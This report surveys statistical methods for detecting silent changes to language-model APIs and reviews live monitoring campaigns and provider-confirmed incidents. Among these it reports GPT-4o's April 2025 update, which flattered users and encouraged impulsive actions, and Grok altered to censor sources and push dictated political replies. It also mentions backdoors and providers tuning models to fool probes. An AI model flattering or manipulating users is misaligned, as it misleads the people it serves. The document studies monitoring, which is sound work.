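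|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1 training example | 512 examples | 10 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1 training example | 512 examples | 10 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of the weights | All of them | 11 |
| Pruning random weights | 1/1,024 of the weights | All of them | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | Standard deviation 0.00003 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the original weights, which confines the update to far fewer dimensions. The training examples are real conversations between users and GPT-4. They resemble what the five models already write, so the changes are subtle.

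Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy by the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered copy gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

An average over all 290 copies is useful for ranking detectors, but it does not measure the chance of catching a real update. The copies range from a model trained on one extra conversation to one with no weights left, and they include no quantized models, changed system prompts or partial rerouting. The area under the curve also does not show where to set the threshold. A hospital that ran a comparison every hour would run 8,760 a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms.

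### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' own detector, log probability tracking, compares two periods in five steps:

1. Send the one-letter probe "x" ten times in each period and record the log probabilities that come back.
2. List every token that appears in any of the 20 replies. Where a reply lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log probability in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
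3. Average each token's log probability separately for each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
5. Pool the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten many times, and recompute S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

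For example, if the log probability of "The" moves from −0.50 to −0.54 and that of "I" from −1.20 to −1.14, S is 0.05. The method is sensitive because each reply contains several precise log probabilities, whereas a text reply shows only which token the software sampled.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this detector with one that measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, described below.

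| Detector | Area under the curve | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap so much that the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but the difference in cost is very large. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting a sample of ten replies takes ten hours.

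The advantage is clearest for pruning. If an area of 0.9 counts as reliable, log probability tracking can detect pruning when at least one weight in 1,024 is removed, compared with one in 16 for the algebra test and half for Model Equality Testing. Low-rank fine-tuning was the hardest change for all three methods to detect. In the smallest model, one step of it moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step.

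### Prompts with tied answers

If a service returns only text, an outsider can use the border inputs proposed in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. These are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. The outsider sends them at the lowest temperature the service allows.

Suppose two tokens have the same score and an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take well over 100,000 replies. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of replies would be enough.

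The paper's phase-transition theorem generalises this example. It measures how detectable a small change is by a squared signal-to-noise ratio, in which the signal is the shift in the token probabilities and the noise comes from random sampling. With two candidate tokens, the ratio is

SNR² = p(1 − p) g² / T²

Here p is the first token's probability, T is the temperature, and g is the rate at which the update moves the gap between the two tokens' scores. If the scores are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than T² does, so the ratio goes to zero. With g = 1 and T = 1, the ratio is 0.25 for a tied pair and 0.20 for a pair whose scores differ by 1. At T = 0.1, the ratios are 25 and 0.005. The theorem requires the update to move the tied scores by different amounts, as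 almost every possible change to the weights does.

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen, but computers store scores with few digits, and rounding that varies with load can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. To find border inputs, the outsider sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This search found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model out of 20,000 prompts.

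The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference replies but not in the new ones, or the reverse. With two equally likely tokens and only three new replies, it would raise a false alarm a quarter of the time, because all three replies would contain the same token that often. With ten new replies, the rate falls to 0.2%. The researchers instead measured how much the token frequencies had changed and averaged the result over five prompts, with 50 reference replies and three new ones for each. Sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

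The border-input method was tested on nine models and a wider range of changes than in the original TinyChange. It reached an area of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. For copies fine-tuned on a single example, the border-input method reached 0.87. Log probability tracking was slightly more accurate on the same benchmark, but it can be used only where the service allows it.

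### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare responses of up to 50 tokens or more. The auditor collects several responses to each of about 25 prompts from a reference model and from the API, then counts the positions at which pairs of responses to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

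agreement within the reference set + agreement within the API set − 2 × agreement between the sets

Suppose every response is "yes" or "no", and the reference answers "yes" half the time while the API does so 90% of the time. Average agreement is 0.5 within the reference set, 0.82 within the API set and 0.5 between them, so the statistic is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2(0.5) = 0.32. The statistic averages zero for identical models, unlike the raw Hamming distance, because it subtracts the disagreement that random sampling causes within each set.

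The count treats each position separately, so it misses changes in how words combine. A model that answers "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability would look the same as one that answers "New Angeles" or "Los York" with equal probability.

Gao and colleagues quantized some models and watermarked others by biasing their choice of words so that software could later recognise the text. With ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm level, the median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4%, but it varied greatly between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantization in two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 6% in Gemma-2 9B. Its false-alarm rate was 4% to 7%, so it had essentially no power in the latter two models. Quantization may have altered their outputs very little.

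Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test detected it more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when Gao and colleagues trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. This supports using probes unrelated to the subject of an update. The test scored much lower on TinyChange, probably because many of that benchmark's changes are so small.

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one API response per prompt. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor also draws about 100 responses from a local copy of the model and uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the API's response among them. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely.

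### Betting on a change in behaviour

An auditor may want to ignore changes that do not matter. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score responses for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and let the auditor choose how large a shift to tolerate. The original and current versions answer the same prompts. The auditor starts with a notional wealth of 1 and after each prompt multiplies it by

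[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b and b′ are the original's and the current version's scores, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the original.

If the versions differ by no more than the tolerance, wealth cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt without increasing the chance of a false alarm. If the versions differ by more, the network can learn to make winning bets. If wealth grew by a factor of 1.3 per prompt, for example, it would pass 20 after 12 prompts.

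Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. On unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, but they ran the test only 24 times per model. That means at most one false alarm per model, which would not be surprising even if the true rate were 10%.

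Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected every one at low tolerances. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one trained to refuse fewer requests. An update with a harmless purpose can therefore change behaviour the provider did not intend to affect. The researchers warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates.

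### Finding a minority of substituted responses

A provider can also answer a small fraction of requests with a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to detect this without accusing honest providers, whose temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words differ.

Their method runs a local copy of the advertised model on each response to compute every token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. It then adds up the differences between actual and expected surprisal across the response and divides the total by its standard deviation. The result, z, is near zero for a typical response and rarely above 3.

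The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, which corrects for settings that shift every response's score together, and counts the responses that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, found the count that each configuration exceeded no more than 5% of the time, and used the largest of these counts. For short responses from one model, the threshold was 7 out of 200.

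The researchers mixed real API responses from cheaper models with local responses from the advertised one. With 200 requests and 10% of responses substituted, the chance of detecting the substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is also the case most like an undisclosed update. The chance of detecting it ranged from 33% to 69% in three combinations. In the fourth, which used long responses from the developer's own platform, it never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the responses came from the older release.

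The highest false-alarm rate on 26 endpoints was 6.9%. Mei and colleagues classed these endpoints as honest from their documentation and a short probe, without inspecting the servers. When adapted to allow for the same legitimate configurations, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution by the main substitutes. Allowing for harmless differences can therefore greatly reduce the power of a detector that compares overall distributions.

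In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test for model substitution by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. They detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In simulations that mixed two models, they detected 95% of cases with a substitution rate as low as 15%. With only 16 controls, a true false-alarm rate as high as 17% would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20.

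Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish substitution from routine changes under a fixed model name and note that the routine changes may be much smaller. They also describe a provider that tunes a new version to give the old answers to the probes it expects. None of the experiments described here includes such a provider.

### Where independence enters

Each detector relies on some form of independence or exchangeability.

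| Detector | Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Without a change, all replies are exchangeable | The random splits that give the p-value |
| Border-input tracking | Replies to the same prompt are independent | The phase-transition theorem and the error bounds |
| Model Equality Testing | The auditor draws prompts and responses independently | The definition of the two samples, and the simulation or shuffling that gives the p-value |
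| Rank-based test | The API's response is exchangeable with the reference responses | The claim that every rank is equally likely |
| Behaviour-shift test | The next betting factor is independent of past wealth | The proof that expected wealth never exceeds 1 |
| API-TAIL | The provider decides independently for each request whether to substitute | The simulated audits that measure power |

A small example shows how a permutation test behaves when exchangeability fails. Suppose a border input has two possible replies, 0 and 1, and the hospital collects four replies a day, getting 0000 on Monday and 1111 on Tuesday. There are 70 ways to split these eight digits into two groups of four, and only two of them completely separate the 0s from the 1s. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, and the test reports a change at the 5% level. Any less extreme result would give a p-value above 5%.

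If the replies were independent fair coin tosses, this false alarm would happen in 0.8% of comparisons. In the sticky stream, each digit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, so the four replies from one day are all the same with probability 0.9³, or 73%. The two days are far enough apart to be practically independent, so the false-alarm rate is 0.73² / 2, or about 27%, even though the service has not changed. The rate is this high because shuffling individual replies treats them as eight separate pieces of evidence when they amount to little more than two.

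Shuffling whole days would preserve the dependence within each day. The hospital would then need at least four days on each side, because three on each side allow only 20 splits and a p-value no lower than 10%. The days would also have to be exchangeable, so a weekly cycle could still cause false alarms.

Border inputs at temperature zero are especially prone to this problem, because their replies vary mainly due to load-dependent rounding and differences between machines. If the replies behaved like the sticky stream, ten in a row would agree 39% of the time rather than 0.2%, and each such run would trigger the simple test for missing tokens.

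The behaviour-shift test works under weaker assumptions than those used in its proof. With zero tolerance, the test is valid as long as each pair of scores is exchangeable given everything that happened before, as in the comparison with a frozen reference copy. If the tolerance is positive, the mix of prompts also matters, because a difference that is acceptable on average may exceed the tolerance while one topic dominates.

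For API-TAIL, the independence assumption mainly affects missed detections. If a provider substitutes responses to 10% of requests, chosen independently, a batch of 200 contains about 20 substituted responses. If it instead substitutes every response during 10% of the hours, an auditor who sends all 200 requests within one hour has a 90% chance of receiving no substituted responses.

### Samples drawn from a pool

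We can learn little about these problems from the laboratory results, because most of the experiments discard the order of the replies. Chauvin and colleagues generated 10,000 replies to each prompt from every model and drew ten at random for each comparison. Gao and colleagues sampled with replacement from stored replies, and Mei and colleagues assembled their simulated audits from a stored collection.

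Random draws from a pool of replies are exchangeable, even if the replies were dependent when the researchers collected them. If a pool contains equal numbers of replies from two kinds of server, ten random draws will usually include some of each, but ten consecutive replies from a live service with sticky routing may all come from one kind.

Chauvin and colleagues added noise from other requests by mixing their 16 test prompts with 48 random ones in each batch. But every batch contained 64 prompts, whereas the load on a live server varies. They also calculated the area of 0.915 from comparisons of each original model with itself, not from the permutation p-values, so it does not show whether the permutation threshold would control false alarms on a live service.

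### One token or a whole process

These detectors compare distributions of individual replies, or of scores computed from them. Log probability tracking and border-input tracking use only the first token of the reply. Model Equality Testing uses many tokens, but one position at a time. None of them tests for a change in the order of replies.

If a routing change turned the replies to a border input from independent coin tosses into the sticky stream, each token's probability would still be one half, so only a method that compares patterns across replies could reliably detect the change. Such a method matters less for detecting weight changes, because these usually also alter the distribution of single replies.

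The dependence-tolerant methods might have a larger advantage in dating a change when replies depend on one another, but these experiments do not measure that because the detector receives separate samples from the two models and has no date to find. To test this, researchers could run a TinyChange model on a server whose load follows a daily cycle, replace the model with an altered copy at a recorded time, and keep the replies in order. They could then compare how accurately PyChEst and log probability tracking date the change in the same stream.

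## Monitoring of live services and updates confirmed by providers

An outsider who finds a change in a live service usually cannot check it, because only the provider knows whether the model was altered, whereas researchers in a laboratory experiment know which copy they altered. Two monitoring campaigns and a handful of incidents that companies later explained give some idea of what real updates look like from outside.

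### An hourly watch on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter probe "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 to 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
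| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate events. At least one was probably harmless. On a model hosted by Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a cosmetic change to the tokenizer.

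Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. The other three appear to be the changes at xAI and Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Endpoints at xAI, Azure and OpenAI averaged about one change every four years, while those at the other seven providers averaged about one a year. Different companies run the two groups of endpoints, so this difference doesn't show that open weights make a service less stable.

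In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a specific change, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

### An alarm rule set by hand

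The laboratory version of log probability tracking gets a p-value by shuffling the replies, but the live monitoring used thresholds instead. Each hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24 by computing S, the average absolute shift in the tokens' log probabilities. They also kept a running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 samples. They flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean.

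They say they set both conditions because there was no ground truth. The fixed minimum filters out small shifts, and the comparison with recent history prevents false alarms on endpoints that always fluctuate widely. A p-value threshold would do neither, because with enough data even a tiny shift is statistically significant. Across about 375,000 hourly comparisons, a threshold of 1% would also have produced about 3,750 false alarms even if the replies had been exchangeable, and probably far more in practice, because load and routing make replies from the same day similar.

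The rule makes the monitoring less sensitive. For S to reach 1.0, the probability of a typical token must rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 changes are therefore large, and the live monitoring would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning, which the same statistic can detect in the laboratory. It would also miss a gradual change, such as an update that shifts the log probabilities by 1.5 in total but reaches users evenly over three days, because neighbouring days would differ by only 0.5.

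The figure of 12 standard deviations also does not imply a known error rate. Such an excess would practically never happen by chance if the values of S were independent and normally distributed, but successive values share almost all their data, and the last 100 hours may not be typical of the service. For example, the two-pool service described earlier, which rarely moves between pools, would look steady for weeks and then trigger the alarm at its next move, although nobody had updated it.

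### A daily watch on 53 endpoints

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a live trial of border-input tracking on 53 endpoints over 23 days, around January 2026. As in the laboratory tests, the researchers used 50 reference replies and three new ones for each of up to five prompts. They collected the new replies once a day. They measured change by the total variation distance, the share of replies that would have to change for the two sets of frequencies to match. For example, if the reference replies are half "A" and half "B" and the new ones are all "A", the distance is 0.5.

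Three replies cannot split evenly between two tokens, so the distance would average about 0.25 even for an unchanged endpoint with two equally likely tokens. A change counted only if the average distance across the prompts stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This rule guards against isolated days when load or routing makes all the replies agree. It also excludes any update that the provider withdrew within four days, and any that fell in the first or last four days of the monitoring period.

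Eight endpoints met the rule, and one of them has a documented explanation. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the redirect silent even though Together AI announced it, because a customer's program would have kept running under the old name.

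Two more of the eight changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, hosted by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap. This evidence is weaker because Together AI's changelog covers only its own changes. The other five changes have no known cause.

The match with the changelog confirms that the method can detect a real update on a live service. But this is only one case, and replacing a whole model is about the easiest change to detect.

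### Abrupt changes that lasted hours

The prompt changes in Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, come closest to the abrupt shift that the changepoint theorems describe. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also quotes xAI's account of the next incident, in which someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to dictate a response on a political topic.

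The third incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to code upstream of the bot reactivated old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

Each of these changes began at a definite moment, as the theorems require, but the July episode was too short. In an hourly record of four months, it would fill 16 of about 2,900 entries. To allow for a segment that short, the list estimator would need cells of about five entries, which are too short for estimating pattern frequencies. The rule from the hourly watch might do better, but the faulty version would fill only 16 of the 24 samples in a window, so the log probabilities would have to shift by 1.5 for S to reach 1.0. A daily probe would have sampled the faulty version once at most, and the four-day rule would have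 discarded that reading. In any case, both campaigns probed models through APIs, while these incidents affected the bot on X.

### A rollout and a rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached users more gradually. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the new version in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

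ChatGPT's combined output therefore came from the old version, then a mixture of the old and new versions, then the new version, then the new version with a different prompt, then another mixture, and finally the old version again. Khaleghi and Ryabko's theorem allows transitions of any form if they become negligible relative to the length of the log. That condition does not help much here, because in a six-month log a one-day transition is negligible, but the two or three days of the flattering version are nearly negligible too.

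The change may have been more abrupt for individual users. The Decoder (2025) reports that the rollback was complete for free users by 29 April and for paying users later that day. If OpenAI switched each account once, each user's outputs changed abruptly, and the change would look gradual only in data pooled from many accounts. The few users in OpenAI's trial before the launch would have had an additional, earlier change. Two outside observers could therefore correctly give different dates for the same update.

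Detection also depends on which stream is monitored. A log of refusals like the hospital's might not have shown the change, because OpenAI describes a model that became more flattering, not one that changed which questions it would answer. OpenAI's own pre-launch tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for deployment tracked flattery.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. This leaves segments far shorter than the 24 weeks that the list estimator needs to average out four weekly cycles.

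### Faults that affected a share of requests

Anthropic traced poor responses in August and September 2025 to three bugs. From 5 August, the first sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a version with a longer context. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix for this bug on 4 September.

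A customer would have received a mixture of normal and faulty responses. Suppose the wrong servers had refused 10% of the hospital's questions and the right ones 2%. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers, the overall refusal rate would rise from 2% to 2.06%, and the hospital would need about 380,000 independent responses on each side of the change for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the share were 16%, the rate would rise to 3.3%, and about 1,300 responses on each side would be enough.

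The share of misrouted requests varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Routing was sticky, meaning that a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones. Faulty responses therefore came in runs, so some users had many and others none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

Sticky routing alone does not violate the theorems' conditions, because pattern frequencies still converge if the share of misrouted conversations is constant and the customer keeps starting new conversations. But the share was not constant after 29 August, and it stayed at the higher level for only six days.

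Meanwhile the other two bugs had begun. On 25 August a misconfiguration made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug, the compiler bug mentioned in the opening section, appeared only with certain batch sizes and could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. According to a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August.

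The provider confirmed changes to Sonnet 4 on 5, 25 and 29 August and 2 and 4 September. The shortest segment, between the last two changes, is two days. A cell a third of that length covers 16 hours and each half covers eight, so the list estimator would mostly detect the difference between day and night.

The company had trouble finding these faults even with full access to its servers. Its evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User reports led to the investigation.

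### Overlapping changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026, three product changes caused a similar pattern without any server fault. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, and a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt. If nothing else changed, a user of Opus 4.6 who kept the default settings went through seven segments.

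| Period in 2026 | Difference from the original set-up |
|---|---|
| Until 4 March | None |
| 4 to 26 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower effort, lost reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits |
| From 20 April | None |

These seven segments come from five processes, since the original set-up returned twice. Khaleghi and Ryabko designed the clustering method for this situation, but the user has to supply the number of processes, and an outsider in April would not have known it was five. The number also varied between users. The first change would not have affected someone who had chosen a reasoning effort by hand, and the second would not have affected someone who never left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation and was at first hard to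 distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

The last change, the length limits, would have been hard for an outside observer to identify. The limits lowered scores by only 3% in one of Anthropic's later evaluations. The company also introduced them on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which would have changed many users' streams anyway.

An outsider found evidence of this episode in ordinary logs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These changes closely match Anthropic's explanation, although it does not confirm all her claims. On their own, such logs would leave some doubt about whether the service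 had changed, because programmers also read less and edit more as a project matures.

Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. This should limit the harm from a bad update, but it will also make changes harder for an outsider to date, because the mix of old and new versions will shift slowly instead of abruptly.

### Two studies of the same GPT-4o snapshot

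Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Tschisgale and Wulff recorded the same snapshot's physics scores from August to October 2025 and report daily and weekly cycles in its performance. Chauvin and colleagues flagged no change in the snapshot between June and December.

Both results can be true, mainly because the alarm rule is insensitive to such cycles. Its day-long windows cannot detect a daily cycle. A weekly cycle would trigger an alarm only if it moved the average log probability by 1.0 from one day to the next, and the waves that Tschisgale and Wulff report are small, each with an amplitude of about 0.015 on a score from 0 to 1.

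The studies also measured different things. One recorded the first token after the letter "x", and the other graded a complete solution to a physics problem. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider could make the model more likely to stop early at busy times. This would shorten answers without altering how they begin, so it would affect only the second measurement. They think such changes are rare.

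If both results are right, the snapshot's stream was a single segment with a repeating pattern, which Khaleghi and Ryabko's extended theorem allows. But the cycles may be noise, for the reasons given earlier and because the scores have no peak at exactly 24 hours. The nearest peaks are at 21.0 and 30.9 hours, whereas a daily rhythm with a weekly variation should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours.

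Averaging the hourly log probabilities for "x" by hour of the day could test one proposed cause, that OpenAI switched to a more heavily compressed model at busy times. If it did, the averages should differ by time of day.

### How long the records are

The live records contain fewer points than the simulated logs on which PyChEst located changes in long-range dependent data.

| Record | Points in time | Interval |
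|---|---|---|
| Hourly watch, endpoint tracked for four months | About 2,900 | 1 hour |
| Hourly watch, average endpoint | About 2,000 | 1 hour |
| GPT-4o physics scores | 693 | 3 hours |
| Border-input watch | 23 | 1 day |
| Simulated hidden rotations with one change | 5,000 to 30,000 | None |

The average endpoint has fewer data points because monitoring started late or ended early for many endpoints, so the average tracking time was only 83 days.

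The table exaggerates the shortfall in one respect, because the simulated changes altered only the order of the values, not their distribution. The changes flagged by the hourly monitoring shifted the log probabilities themselves by a large amount, which a few dozen samples can reveal. The live records are very short for detecting a change in order alone. With 23 daily entries of 0 or 1, the recommended limit allows patterns of length four, but there are 16 such patterns and only 20 positions where one could start.

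Probing more often would collect points faster, but it would not shorten the time needed to observe a weekly cycle. An hourly probe takes seven months to collect 5,000 points and more than three years to collect 30,000. A probe every minute would collect 30,000 in three weeks and, at GPT-4.1's prices, cost less than ten dollars a year, but those three weeks would contain only three weekends. If the stream has a weekly cycle, the list estimator needs segments of at least six weeks, and 83 days is one day too short for two of them.

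### What providers promise

Most promises about fixed versions cover only the model, but most of the confirmed faults arose in the software around it. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. The 2025 faults are consistent with that promise because they came from routing, configuration and a compiler. Anthropic also states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be slight. It has since promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, including subtle ones.

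Hourly monitoring flagged no changes in OpenAI's API models over 6.9 endpoint-years, which is some evidence that the models were stable. This evidence is limited because smaller changes would not have triggered the alarm. Even if large changes happened 0.43 times a year on each endpoint, a record of this length would contain none about one time in 20.

VentureBeat reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts after the May 2025 incident. Less than two months later, the upstream update added old instructions to the bot. A published prompt is useful to an outsider only if the service uses that prompt and no other instructions.

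Even an exact version name may not guarantee a particular model, as Together AI's redirect shows. The software company Nanonets writes on its blog that Google did something similar in May 2025, when it began answering requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 with a version dated 6 May. A vendor's blog is a weak source, and the word "preview" in the name suggests that Google had not promised long-term stability.

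### Obstacles to monitoring

A provider can unintentionally make cheap probes more expensive. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when they were sent through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Paying for 16 tokens when only the first is needed raises the yearly cost of an hourly probe from $0.14 to about $1.70. That is still cheap compared with running a benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, an earlier project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

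In a later survey for the border-input method, the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. For some reasoning models, they had to pay for extra reasoning tokens with every query. Two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service hid the reasoning, so they could not see the first token.

Other services change the request. *API-TAIL* examined 37 endpoints for two open-weight models and excluded ten because they used 4-bit weights, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the requested temperature. Border inputs would be much less sensitive on a service that ignores the requested temperature.

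Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that recognised the probes and returned stored answers would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. They are still monitoring several APIs, and Chauvin says that a website for live results is in progress.
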